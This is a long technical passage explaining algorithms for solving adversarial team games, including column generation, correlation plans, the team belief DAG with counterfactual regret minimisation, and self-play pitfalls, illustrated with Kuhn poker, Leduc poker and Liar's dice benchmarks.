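### Why a few plans are enough

Suppose the team has an optimal strategy for this game that mixes 1,000 joint plans. It can shift probability among these plans without changing its guarantee, as long as its payoff against each of the opponent's 97 sequences stays the same and the probabilities still sum to 1. These conditions give 98 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, so such a shift exists. The team can continue the shift until one plan's probability reaches 0, then drop that plan. Repeating this leaves at most 98 plans.

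Celli and Gatti reduce the number of plans needed by one more. A linear program with 98 constraints has an optimal solution in which at most 98 variables are nonzero. One of these is the value of the game, which leaves at most 97 for joint plans. Some TMECor therefore uses no more joint plans than the adversary has sequences. Given the right plans, the team can compute their probabilities with a small linear program, so the problem is NP-hard only because those plans are hard to find.

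### Adding plans until nothing helps

*Column generation* searches for the plans while it solves the game. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson used the idea on network flows in 1958, and the name comes from the payoff table, where each joint plan is a column. The algorithm starts with a plan or two and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game in which the team may use only the plans found so far. This gives the team's best mixture of them, the payoff v that the mixture guarantees, and an adversary strategy that holds each of these plans to at most v.
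2. Among all joint plans, find the one that earns the most against that adversary strategy.
3. If it earns more than v, add it to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

When the algorithm stops, no joint plan earns more than v against the adversary's strategy, so no mixture of plans does either. The team's strategy guarantees it at least v and the adversary's strategy prevents it from earning more, so the two strategies form a TMECor of the full game. The algorithm must stop because each round adds a new plan and there are finitely many plans.

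The matching game has four joint plans. Celli and Gatti start with an adversary who randomises evenly, and the team's best response is the first plan.

| Team's plans so far | Team's guarantee | Adversary's strategy | Best joint plan against it | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Fair coin | Both heads | 1/2 |
| Both heads | 0 | Always tails | Both tails | 1 |
| Both heads, both tails | 1/2 | Fair coin | Either of the two | 1/2 |

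No other plan improves on 1/2, so the algorithm stops without evaluating the plans in which the teammates choose different actions. With m actions instead of two, it adds one matching plan per round until it has all m. Four teammates with ten actions each have 10,000 joint plans, and the algorithm needs ten of them.

A similar loop failed for teammates who randomise independently. It stopped at the equilibrium worth 0 because neither teammate could do better alone. The guarantee also falls to 0 here, in the second row, but the loop continues because step 2 changes both teammates' actions together.

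The same thing happens in the signalling game, in which one teammate sees a bit and announces it publicly. The algorithm first finds one code, either honest or reversed. The adversary learns to read it, and the team's guarantee drops to −1. The team's best response is the other code, and mixing the two evenly gives the one-time pad, which guarantees 0.

Each entry in the last column of the table is the most any joint plan earns against a particular adversary strategy, which is an upper limit on the value of the game. The team's guarantee is a lower limit. In the matching game, the upper limit is already 1/2 in the first row. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the algorithm stops when the two limits are within ε of each other, neither side can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

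### The best response as an integer program

Step 2 takes the most computation because finding a team's best response is itself NP-hard. Celli and Gatti express it as an *integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a variable for each sequence of each teammate and one for each ending of the game. An ending's variable can be 1 only if every teammate plays towards that ending, and is otherwise 0. The program maximises the sum of the payoffs of the endings whose variables are 1, each weighted by the probability that chance and the adversary play towards that ending.

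An integer program solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program whose optimal value is an upper limit on the true answer. The solver then makes two copies of the problem, fixing one variable at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second. It repeats this in each copy, discarding any whose upper limit is no higher than the value of the best integer solution found so far. When the limits are loose, the solver can discard fewer copies and has to split many more.

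Celli and Gatti's limits can be very loose. Suppose two teammates each pick heads or tails and the team scores 1 whatever happens. If fractions are allowed, each teammate can play half of heads and half of tails, and each of the four endings can then have the value 1/2. The program therefore gives a payoff of 2, although the team always scores 1.

The method was still a large advance on listing every plan, which became impractical in Celli and Gatti's random games once the trees were five moves deep. Column generation solved random games with more than 2,000 endings within an hour. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the same algorithm on six-card Kuhn poker, which has only 1,560 endings, it hadn't finished after five hours.

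### Averaging past play

In 2018, Farina and colleagues instead fixed the whole plan of one teammate, the *pivot*. This leaves a game between the other teammate and the adversary in which neither forgets anything. The full game is then equivalent to one where the team secretly picks the pivot's plan and the other teammate plays knowing that plan. This is an ordinary two-sided game, but it has a separate branch for each of the pivot's plans, so the algorithm never writes it out.

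*Fictitious team-play* builds a coordinated strategy one plan at a time. It adapts *fictitious play*, a 1951 method in which each side repeatedly plays a best response to the other's average play so far. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages converge to an equilibrium. Fictitious team-play finds the team's best response by running two integer programs in parallel. One of them needs whole-number variables only for the action sequences of one team member, called the pivot.

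Convergence can be slow. In the matching game, if every tie goes to heads, the team alternates between playing two heads and playing two tails. After an odd number t of rounds, its average strategy guarantees a payoff of (t−1)/(2t), which is 1/3 after three rounds and about 0.495 after 101. Column generation finds the exact answer after two plans.

This approach is attractive because no single round has to be perfect. Farina and colleagues limited each best-response computation to 15 seconds and used the best plan found by then, although the convergence theorem assumes exact best responses. In Kuhn poker with seven cards, fictitious team-play came within 1% of the payoff range in six and a half minutes, while column generation needed 2 hours 50 minutes to finish. In the larger Leduc poker, where each player holds one private card and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting, column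 generation ran out of memory.

That 1% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is 0.06 chips per hand, about twice what the seven-card game is worth to the team. Reducing it further is also slow. When Zhang and colleagues ran fictitious team-play on the four-card game for 100 hours, it reached 0.05% of the range in 45 minutes and then hovered around 0.1%.

### Letting one teammate randomise

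In 2020, Zhang and colleagues modified column generation so that each column fixes a plan for every teammate except one, who may randomise. A single column can therefore represent many joint plans. The integer program is also smaller, because only the teammates with fixed plans need whole-number variables. For 12-card Kuhn poker, Celli and Gatti's program needs 17,160 whole-number variables, one for each ending of the game, while this one needs 97.

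The team's chance of playing towards an ending is now the product of a probability r₁, for the teammate who randomises, and a variable r₂ that is 0 or 1. Products are not linear, but three inequalities on a new variable w reproduce this one exactly:

$$w\le r_1,\qquad w\le r_2,\qquad w\ge r_1+r_2-1.$$

The constraints force w to equal r₁ when r₂ is 1 and to be 0 when r₂ is 0. But if the solver allows fractions for r₂, both variables can be 1/2. Then w can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the game that always pays 1 again appears to pay 2.

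The remedy is to add equations that Zhang and colleagues call *associated constraints*. If the first teammate plays heads with probability 1/2, then the probability that both play heads and the probability that the first plays heads while the second plays tails must add up to 1/2. Adding all such equations brings the total in the example back to 1. Every real strategy already satisfies them, so they exclude only solutions that don't correspond to a strategy. On Kuhn poker with ten cards, the algorithm took five seconds with these equations and almost three hours without them.

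Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops, even though there are infinitely many columns in which a teammate randomises. Their upper limit for Kuhn poker with four cards is more than 280 billion rounds, but the algorithm took only 14. With 12 cards, it took 52 rounds and ended with a mixture of ten columns, where theory allows up to 97. In Leduc poker with three ranks of cards, it took 1,022 rounds and ended with a mixture of 63 columns.

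In the Leduc game, the algorithm needed 82 minutes to finish but only 87 seconds to come within a tolerance of 1% of the payoff range. As in Kuhn poker, this is too loose. The tolerance amounts to 0.21 chips per hand, and the game is worth about 0.215 to the team, so a strategy that meets the tolerance might guarantee almost nothing.

Their method also handles larger teams. They tested it on Kuhn poker with up to seven players, though in those games the teammates had a real choice only on their first turn.

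### Correlation plans

Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*, reached a similar integer program by starting from von Stengel and Forges's work on private recommendations to players with different interests. A team doesn't need the incentive constraints used in that work. Without them, a correlation device can produce the same set of joint behaviors in two players whether or not they are teammates.

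Von Stengel and Forges describe that set with a *correlation plan*. For each pair of sequences that can occur together, one per player, it gives the probability that the device assigns both. The number of pairs is manageable, and the team's payoff is linear in these probabilities. If we also had a short list of linear constraints that only genuine correlation plans satisfy, we could find the TMECor with one linear program.

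The obvious constraints are equations like those above, which require the probability of a pair of sequences to equal the sum of the probabilities of the pairs formed by replacing one player's sequence with each of its possible continuations. In the matching game these equations are enough, and the linear program directly gives probability 1/2 to both heads and 1/2 to both tails.

In other games, the equations allow strategies that no team can carry out. Suppose each teammate privately sees a random bit and then answers yes or no, without knowing the other's bit. The team scores 1 if the answers match, except when both bits are 1, in which case the answers must differ. A joint plan fixes four answers, one for each teammate and bit. Winning in the first three cases requires all four answers to be the same, so the team then loses when both bits are 1. The team can therefore win at most three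 times in four. Now suppose that, for each pair of bits, the two winning pairs of answers each occur half the time. Each teammate then says yes half the time whatever the other one sees, so all the equations hold, and the linear program gives a payoff of 1.

Such cases cannot arise in triangle-free games. Suppose each teammate has two information sets that they reach by the same moves of their own. Pairing one teammate's sets with the other's gives four pairs, and in a triangle-free game, both sets can be reached in the same play for at most two of these pairs. In the example with private bits, this is possible for all four. The obvious constraints suffice in triangle-free games, which is why a team can compute its TMECor in polynomial time. Farina and colleagues show that Goofspiel, where every chance event is public, is triangle-free, but none of the poker or dice games they tested are.

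For the remaining games, they restore the whole-number requirement for only one teammate. If one teammate's play is fixed and the equations hold, the correlation plan is genuine, and every correlated strategy is a mixture of such plans. For teams of two, Zhang and colleagues regard these equations as equivalent to their associated constraints, and they expected the two algorithms to run at similar speeds.

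In fact the 2021 algorithm solved three-rank Leduc poker in 2 minutes 23 seconds, on a slower machine. Part of the difference may lie in the game tree, because Zhang and colleagues list 249,480 endings for a game that has 6,477. Part of it comes from better engineering:

- The algorithm first solves the best-response problem with fractions allowed. If the answer happens to be a plan of the right type, no integer program is necessary. In Goofspiel one never was.
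- When it does solve an integer program, it keeps every plan the solver came across, not only the best.
- It starts from 1,000 plans that the players generate by learning against each other. On Liar's dice with three-sided dice, in which players bid on the dice everyone has hidden, this cut the time from about four minutes to 72 seconds. On one Leduc game it made matters worse, and the time rose from 110 to 209 seconds.

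### How few plans a team can get by with

Farina and colleagues also limited the number of plans in the mixture, with one teammate randomising in each, and measured how much the team could still guarantee. In Goofspiel, two plans were enough to reach the optimum, although the general bound is 1,630. In 12-card Kuhn poker with the adversary acting last, the team could guarantee −0.0227 chips per hand with one plan, −0.0153 with two and −0.0141 with three, against an optimum of −0.0140.

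Human partners could memorise two or three plans and agree on a signal for choosing among them, but so few plans don't always come close to the optimum. Farina and colleagues describe two or three plans as near-optimal in all their games, yet in three-rank Leduc poker three plans earned the team 0.191 chips out of a possible 0.215, about 11% short. When the adversary acted second, two plans earned only three quarters of the optimum.

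### Where the method is fast and where it stalls

*Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022) refined the approach again by building both sides' strategies piece by piece, not only the team's. In some games this was more than ten times as fast as the 2021 algorithm. Carminati and colleagues timed the refined version in 2026, and the last column below shows their figures. The 2018 and 2021 figures come from Farina and colleagues, and the 2020 figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The machines and stopping rules differ, so only large differences are meaningful. In every game the third player is the adversary.

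| Game | Team's information sets | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | Refined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 96 | over 6 h | 10 s | 5 s | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 456 | over 6 h | 82 min | 2 min 23 s | 46 s |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 1,023 | over 6 h | – | 1 min 12 s | 11 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 1,240 | – | – | – | 28 min |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 10,924 | over 6 h | – | over 6 h | 3 h 19 min |
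| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 99,168 | – | – | – | over 6 h |

Column generation works best in games like Kuhn poker, where the players hide a lot from each other but make few decisions. Two teammates can hold 132 different pairs of cards from a pack of 12, but the integer program grows with the decisions each teammate can face alone, and each extra card adds only eight of those. The main rival method, which tracks what the whole team could know, runs out of memory on this game.

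The algorithm scales poorly to long games with many decisions. Each information set adds whole-number variables to the integer program, and in the worst case the solver's work grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Other factors also affect the running time. Three-sided Liar's dice has more than twice as many information sets as three-rank Leduc poker but takes a quarter of the time. This may be because the algorithm had to solve an integer program only eight times for the dice game in the 2021 runs, compared with 171 times for the Leduc game.

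Theory is little help in predicting such differences. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) describes the guarantees for column generation as weak or absent, and the limit of 280 billion rounds for a game that took 14 illustrates this. To know in advance how long its computation will take, a team needs a method whose running time depends on something it can measure from the rules of the game.

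## How can a team be rewritten as one player who forgets nothing?

A coordinator who sees each teammate's private information when choosing for them has to forget it before choosing for the next. A coordinator who never sees that information has nothing to forget, but must tell each teammate in advance what to do for any private information they might have. Using the second coordinator turns the team game into an ordinary two-player game with perfect recall. How hard that game is to solve depends mostly on how much teammates can know that their partners don't, which anyone can work out from the rules.

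### A coordinator who never sees the cards

Suppose Alice and Bob collude against Carol in a game where each player gets one of three cards, a jack, a queen or a king. The coordinator hears every bet but sees no cards, so at the start six deals are possible. The coordinator instructs Alice to bet with a king and check otherwise. Alice checks, so she doesn't have the king, and four deals remain. The coordinator then gives Bob an instruction for each card he might hold.

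Carminati and colleagues use three terms for what happens here:

- A *belief* is a set of positions that the coordinator still considers possible and can't tell apart. It is only a set, with no probabilities attached.
- A *prescription* names one action for every information set that the player to move might be in. Alice has three possible cards and two actions, so there are eight prescriptions for her first move.
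- An *observation* is what the coordinator learns after each move, which narrows the belief.

Alice and Bob don't need a real coordinator if they secretly draw the coordinator's complete plan before the deal. The plan depends only on what they both know, so each can work out alone which prescription applies.

This coordinator remembers everything, so by Kuhn's theorem the coordinator can randomise separately at each decision instead of choosing a whole plan at random. Alice and Bob still have to fix the results of those random choices before play, because Bob needs to know which instruction Alice was following.

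### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied several controllers who run one system, such as a communication network, and share only some of their data. In their simplest example, two controllers see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit before choosing between two actions.

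Each controller's rule assigns an action to each of the four combinations of common and private bits, so each controller has 16 possible rules and there are 256 pairs of rules to compare. A coordinator who sees only the common bit chooses a prescription for each controller, which maps the private bit to an action. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for each value of the common bit, so it compares only 32 pairs in total.

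An older method improved one controller's rule at a time while holding the others fixed. It stops when no controller can improve the result by changing only its own rule. That result may be far from the best, just as teammates in the matching game can get stuck at the equilibrium worth 0. A coordinator turns this into a problem with a single decision-maker, which standard methods for planning under uncertainty can solve. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that other researchers had already used versions of the coordinator approach for particular patterns of information sharing.

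These controllers have no opponent. Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues added one in *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022). Their algorithm copies the moves of chance and the adversary from the original game tree and replaces each teammate's move with a choice of prescription by the coordinator. They proved that a Nash equilibrium of the resulting two-player game gives a TMECor of the original. Later in 2022, *Team Belief DAG* combined this conversion with a similar one that Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm had derived from graph theory. The 2026 paper by Carminati and colleagues is the fullest version and also covers games between two teams.

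### What the coordinator may observe

The coordinator must never learn anything that a teammate who moves later won't know. To enforce this, Carminati and colleagues link two positions at the same depth of the tree if one of the team's information sets contains both of them, or contains a later position reached from each. If two positions are not linked, every teammate who moves from then on can tell which of the two occurred.

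After each prescription, the coordinator lists the positions that could follow, allowing only the prescribed actions where a teammate moves and every action where chance or the adversary moves. It then splits the list into groups of positions linked directly or through other positions on the list. It observes which group contains the true position, and that group becomes its new belief.

Positions are joined into one belief only through links between positions still on the list. Suppose position 2 is linked to both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not linked to each other. If all three are possible, they form a single belief. If the team's own plan has ruled out position 2, nothing joins 1 to 3, and the coordinator may learn which of them occurred.

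Earlier conversions, including the one from 2022, did not account for this and grouped positions as if the team might have played anything. In one family of games built to show the difference, the new rule produced a structure with about 1,000 arrows, compared with 30 million under the old rule.

### The belief game for the signalling game

Carminati and colleagues convert the signalling game, in which one teammate sees a bit and makes a public announcement before the other teammate and the adversary guess it, into what they call the *belief game*:

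1. After chance picks the bit, two positions are possible. The first teammate can tell them apart, but the second, who hears only the announcement, may not be able to. The two positions therefore have a link, and the coordinator's belief contains both.
2. The coordinator prescribes an announcement for each bit. There are four prescriptions: tell the truth, reverse the bit, always announce 0, or always announce 1.
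3. The first teammate makes the announcement, and the coordinator updates their belief.
4. The coordinator prescribes a guess for the second teammate, and the adversary guesses too.

The coordinator's belief in step 4 depends on the prescription in step 2.

| Prescription | Possible bits after hearing 0 | Possible bits after hearing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse the bit | 1 | 0 |
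| Always announce 0 | 0 or 1 | – |
| Always announce 1 | – | 0 or 1 |

If the coordinator prescribes the truth or its reverse, they know the bit by step 4 and can prescribe the right guess. The adversary hears the same announcement but doesn't know which prescription produced it. By choosing each of the two prescriptions with probability 1/2, the coordinator plays the one-time pad and secures the team's TMECor value of 0.

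To do this, the forgetful coordinator had to pick a plan at random in advance. The new coordinator remembers the code, so it needs only a single coin flip at the first decision.

### Why the two games are equivalent

Carminati and colleagues prove that every joint plan of the team corresponds to exactly one plan of the coordinator in the belief game, and that both plans earn the same payoff against every plan of the opponent. An equilibrium of the belief game therefore gives a TMECor of the original game. Joint plans count as the same here if they differ only in situations that the plans themselves rule out. The theorem also assumes that players always know how many moves have been made.

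A joint plan is easy to turn into a coordinator's plan. At each belief, the coordinator prescribes the actions that the joint plan assigns to the information sets involved.

Converting the coordinator's plan back into a joint plan needs more care, because a joint plan must fix a single action at each information set. If the coordinator's plan could reach the same information set through two different beliefs, it might prescribe heads under one and tails under the other, and a teammate who couldn't tell the two cases apart would not know which to play.

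A plan of the coordinator can't prescribe two different actions at the same information set. Suppose one plan can lead to two different beliefs in the same round. The plan fixes the coordinator's own choices, so the paths to these beliefs must have separated at an observation. An observation separates positions only if they are not linked, meaning that no later information set of the team contains successors of both. The two beliefs therefore have no team information set in common.

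In the signalling game, the prescriptions to tell the truth and to reverse it each leave two guesses to fix, one for each announcement, so each gives four plans. The other two prescriptions each leave one guess, so each gives two plans. The coordinator therefore has 12 plans, as many as the team has distinct joint plans.

### From a tree to a graph

The belief game has perfect recall, so any method for two-player zero-sum games can solve it, but it can be enormous. If the original game lasts d moves, with at most b actions at each decision, the belief game can have up to b^(d(2k+1)) positions, where k is the original game's information complexity, which measures how unequal the teammates' information can become. Carminati and colleagues give examples that come close to this limit.

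Much of the belief game's size comes from repetition. It gives the coordinator a separate decision point for every sequence of prescriptions and observations, even when two sequences end in the same belief. What can happen next depends only on the belief, so decision points with the same belief can be merged. The result is a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), in which arrows never form a loop but several paths can lead to the same point, unlike in a tree. *Team Belief DAG* takes its name from this structure.

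Suppose the players start a new signalling game whenever the last one reaches one particular ending, and otherwise stop. In each round, two prescriptions for the first teammate can lead to that ending, because it fixes only the announcement for the bit that actually came up, and the announcement for the other bit can be either one. After ten rounds, the tree therefore contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the coordinator's first decision in the eleventh round. The graph contains only one, because the coordinator knows exactly which position they are in, whatever they prescribed earlier.

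An algorithm can build the graph directly from the original game, without building the tree. Carminati and colleagues give the following sizes for three-player games with two teammates:

| Game | Positions in the original game | Positions in the belief game | Arrows in the team's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 3,001 | 6.8 million | 337,000 |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 618 million | 15.6 million |
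| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 27,622 | 71 million | 216,000 |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 million |

The adversary's graph is much smaller, with 1,860 arrows in the Leduc game, because a single player with perfect recall needs no prescriptions for anyone else. Merging saves the most in long games such as Liar's dice, where more sequences can lead to the same belief.

### Information complexity

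Individual players have perfect recall, so at any position each teammate's most recent information set contains everything that teammate has learned. For each group of positions joined by links, formed without regard to what the team's plan rules out, we can count the different most recent information sets of all the teammates. The information complexity, k, is the largest such count in the game, for either side.

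If k is 1, the coordinator in the original game never forgets anything. In the matching game, k is 2, one for each teammate, however many actions they can choose from. In the signalling game, k is 3, with two for the possible bits the first teammate saw and one for the particular announcement the second heard.

These information sets determine what the coordinator can believe and prescribe. The team's plan either doesn't reach a given information set or picks one of at most b actions there, which gives b+1 possibilities. With k information sets, there are at most (b+1)^k combinations, and each one fixes both the positions that remain possible and the prescription. If |H| is the number of positions in the original game, the graph for each side has at most

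$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

arrows. The length of the game now matters only through |H|. With ten moves, two actions per decision and k = 6, the limit for the tree is 2¹³⁰, or about 10³⁹, but the graph has at most 2,187 arrows for each position of the original game.

Carminati and colleagues use four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two as an example. Everyone sees the bets and the shared cards, so only each player's two private cards are hidden. Each of the two teammates can have 1,326 possible hands, so k is at most 2,652. This is very small compared with the number of positions, as even two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ endings. But k is still far too large for the method, because even with only two actions per decision, 3^2653 has 1,266 digits.

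The order of moves can change k. In one version of the satisfiability game, one teammate gives a value to a variable and the other picks a variable from a clause. k equals the number of variables if the teammate who gives the value moves first, and the number of clauses if that teammate moves second.

### Why the number of actions matters

Carminati and colleagues turn a problem about graphs into a game to show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve all such games in a running time that is exponential only in k. A small k therefore does not guarantee that a game is easy to solve when the players have many actions.

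A *clique* is a set of points in a graph that are all directly joined. In the game, chance gives each of two teammates a number from 1 to m, and each names a point without knowing the other's number. They win if they name the same point when their numbers match, or two joined points when their numbers differ. The team can win every time if and only if the graph contains a clique of m points. If it does, the teammates can agree on a numbering of the clique and each name the point that matches their number.

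Each teammate has only m information sets, so k is at most 2m, but the number of actions equals the number of points in the graph. Researchers believe that no algorithm can find cliques in time polynomial in the size of the graph, with an exponent that stays fixed as m grows. Such an algorithm would exist if the time needed to solve team games depended exponentially on k alone.

The number of actions matters much less if everyone on a team always knows which actions the team has taken, as in poker, where players bet in public. We can then replace each choice among many actions with a series of choices between two, without raising k, and the limit becomes proportional to 3^k · |H| · log A, where A is the number of different actions in the game. Carminati and colleagues also show that, under another standard assumption, no algorithm can do much better than exponential in k.

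### Learning from regret

On these graphs, Carminati and colleagues run *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a family of methods used in many strong poker programs. Two simulated players play the game many times and adjust their strategies after each round. A player's *regret* after T rounds is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy in hindsight in every round.

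In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both sides gives an equilibrium. If x̄ and ȳ are the average strategies of the team and the adversary over T rounds, u is the team's payoff, and R_T and R_A are the two regrets, then

$$\max_{x}u(x,\bar y)-\min_{y}u(\bar x,y)=\frac{R_T+R_A}{T}.$$

The left side is the gap between the most the team could earn against ȳ and the least it could earn with x̄. If regret grows more slowly than T, the gap shrinks to 0 and the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

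CFR tracks regret separately at each decision point. Under one common rule, *regret matching*, the player chooses each action in proportion to how much they regret not having used it so far, and ignores actions with negative regret. Each round of CFR has two passes. The first works down from the start of the game and computes how often the player's current strategy reaches each decision point. The second works back up from the endings, computes what each action would have earned, and updates the regrets.

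In the matching game, suppose that the adversary's choice is hidden and everyone starts with fair coins. After prescribing heads for the first teammate, the coordinator finds that heads for the second would have won half the time and tails never, so they regret not always prescribing heads in that case. After tails, they likewise regret not always prescribing tails. From the second round on, the coordinator always makes the teammates match and secures 1/2. If two teammates ran the same rule separately, each would find that heads and tails both earn 1/4, so they would have no regrets, keep flipping fair coins and stay at 1/4.

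CFR needs only small changes to work on a graph. If several arrows lead to a decision point, the algorithm adds up the probabilities along them, then passes the point's value back to every parent. Carminati and colleagues prove that this gives the same strategies in every round as CFR on the full tree, but each round takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph.

With payoffs between −1 and 1, the error after T rounds is guaranteed to be at most proportional to |H|√(k log b / T). This bound is very pessimistic. For five-rank Leduc poker, it guarantees an error of 10⁻⁴ only after about 10¹⁹ rounds, but the solver reached that error in five seconds once it had built the graph. Part of the gap is due to the experiments using a faster variant called predictive CFR+.

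### Beliefs or columns?

In 2026, Carminati and colleagues compared their method with the most refined version of column generation. Each method could use up to six hours and 60 gigabytes of memory. The times below cover both building the graph and reaching an error of 10⁻⁴.

| Game | k | CFR on the graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 12 | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
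| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 6 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 4 | 43 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 6 | 1.2 s | 11 s |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

Neither method is better overall. In Kuhn poker with 12 cards, a teammate can hold any of 12 cards and has two actions, so a single move has 4,096 possible prescriptions, even though the whole game has only 33,001 positions. The Leduc game with up to five bets has more than a million positions but very little private information. Extra betting makes its graph longer without giving the coordinator more cards to consider at once, but it slows column generation badly.

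Column generation had a slight hardware advantage in the comparison, because its integer-programming solver could use four processor threads and CFR used one. The column-generation code handled only two teammates against one adversary. The graph method solved larger games between teams, including Liar's dice with two-sided dice and three players on each side, in 15 seconds.

k gives a useful warning before anyone starts a computation, but the running time also depends on other features of the game. Kuhn poker with six cards has a higher k than Liar's dice with four faces, yet took about one second against two and a half minutes, because the dice game has 175 times as many positions.

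### Combining the two methods

*DAG-Based Column Generation for Adversarial Team Games* (Zhang, An and Zeng, 2024) combines both methods. Its algorithm runs column generation on a small but growing part of the graph. In each round, it finds the team's best response in the original game, translates that joint plan into beliefs and prescriptions, and adds them to that part.

The graph helps because it can recombine parts of different plans. Suppose the adversary first chooses left or right, and the team's two plans so far are "up after left, up after right" and "down after left, down after right". Ordinary column generation can only mix these two plans. If the coordinator observes the adversary's choice, the graph built from them also contains "up after left, down after right" and "down after left, up after right". With ten such situations instead of two, a pair of plans can be recombined into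 1,024 plans, which column generation might otherwise have to find one by one.

Letting one teammate randomise in each column works badly here because every action with positive probability adds more prescriptions to the graph, so Zhang and colleagues use plans without randomisation. They prove that their method can converge exponentially faster than earlier column generation in the worst case. In their experiments it was at least 100 times as fast as the best existing methods and solved some games that had not been solvable before.

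### A smaller conversion with a problem

*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) avoids the large number of prescriptions by adding branches to the converted game. Before each teammate's move, there is a branch for every card that the partner might hold, and the coordinator then chooses a single action for the teammate instead of one for every possible card. For two teammates who each move once with 12 possible cards and two actions, this gives on the order of (11×2)² = 484 branches, compared with on the order of (2¹²)², or about 17 million, with prescriptions.

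The converted games are smaller. For six-card Kuhn poker, the new game has 23,161 positions, compared with 34 million under the 2022 conversion. On the four games that both methods could handle, the paper reports that its method was between 168 and 694 times as fast. In the 694-fold case, it took 144 seconds, while the 2022 method took more than 27 hours. But when both methods ran for 20,000 rounds on three-card Kuhn poker, the advantage was only a factor of 3.4. The 2022 code was not public, so these comparisons use the paper's own reconstruction of it.

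The paper also states that an equilibrium of the converted game always gives a TMECor. Unless P = NP, this can't be right if the coordinator in that game has perfect recall. In the satisfiability game, two teammates each move once, so the converted game would be only polynomially larger than the original. Linear programming could then solve the converted game, and therefore the satisfiability problem, in polynomial time.

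The likely explanation is that the coordinator still forgets. *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm for Solving Large-Scale Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, describes a coordinator who knows the private information of only the teammate about to move. Such a coordinator would have to forget the first teammate's card when the second moves. The strategies in the two games might still match, but CFR's guarantee would not apply, because it requires perfect recall.

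The paper does not compare its method with the team belief DAG. Carminati and colleagues report much shorter times for similar games, with 1.2 seconds instead of 144 for six-card Kuhn poker and half a second instead of 240 seconds for three-rank Leduc poker. The machines and stopping rules may differ, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

### Refining a strategy during play

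With perfect recall restored, teams can also use a technique that helped programs beat professionals at two-player poker. Those programs computed a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, in advance and then worked out a better one for the situation they had reached. *Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games* extends this to teams. It uses the team belief DAG to set up the rest of the game and column generation to improve the blueprint there, so the team can stop at any time and use the best strategy found so far. If the blueprint mixes only a few plans, the procedure takes polynomial time apart from finding the team's best responses, which is still NP-hard.

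## How are teams trained when the game is too large to write down?

Column generation and the belief graph both need a description of the whole game tree. No computer could store the tree of Google Research Football, a simulated football game that researchers use as a test. A full match has 11 players a side and lasts 3,000 steps. Researchers train teams for such games with *reinforcement learning*. Each player has a policy, usually a neural network, that picks actions from what the player observes. The players try out actions in simulation, and the training algorithm makes those that led to high rewards more likely.

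The simulated players also need opponents. In *self-play*, these are copies of themselves. OpenAI Five, which trained against itself and its own earlier versions, beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. The same year, another system reached human level at capture the flag in the video game Quake III. Its training varied each player's partners and opponents, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes. Neither training method was designed to find an equilibrium. McAleer, Farina and colleagues point out in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* that such methods have no basis in game theory, so there is no reason to expect them to reach a TMECor.

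### Where self-play goes wrong

*Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a team version of rock-paper-scissors. Each team has two players, who each choose 0 or 1. A team plays rock if both choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they differ.

Suppose all four players choose 1 with the same probability p, and count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Choosing 1 then earns a player 1 − 3p(1−p) more than choosing 0. This advantage is always at least 1/4, so whatever p they start from, the players drift towards 1 until both teams always play scissors. No player gains by switching alone, because that produces paper, which loses to scissors. If both teammates switched, they would play rock and win every time. Learning therefore leads to the same kind of bad Nash equilibrium as in the matching game.

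Xu and colleagues also prove that in one game, larger teams almost always get stuck. Players again choose 0 or 1, and the team with more 1s usually wins by the difference. The exception is that a team whose players all choose 0 never loses, and it wins C against a team whose players all choose 1. Both teams should therefore always choose 0, but a player whose teammates are undecided does better with 1. With ten players a side and C = 1, self-play can't reach the all-0 equilibrium if the chance that a player's nine teammates all choose 0 starts at or below about 1/13. If they start by flipping fair coins, that chance is 1/512. The theorem covers any learning rule that keeps favouring an action that has always looked better, including several that reach equilibrium in two-player games.

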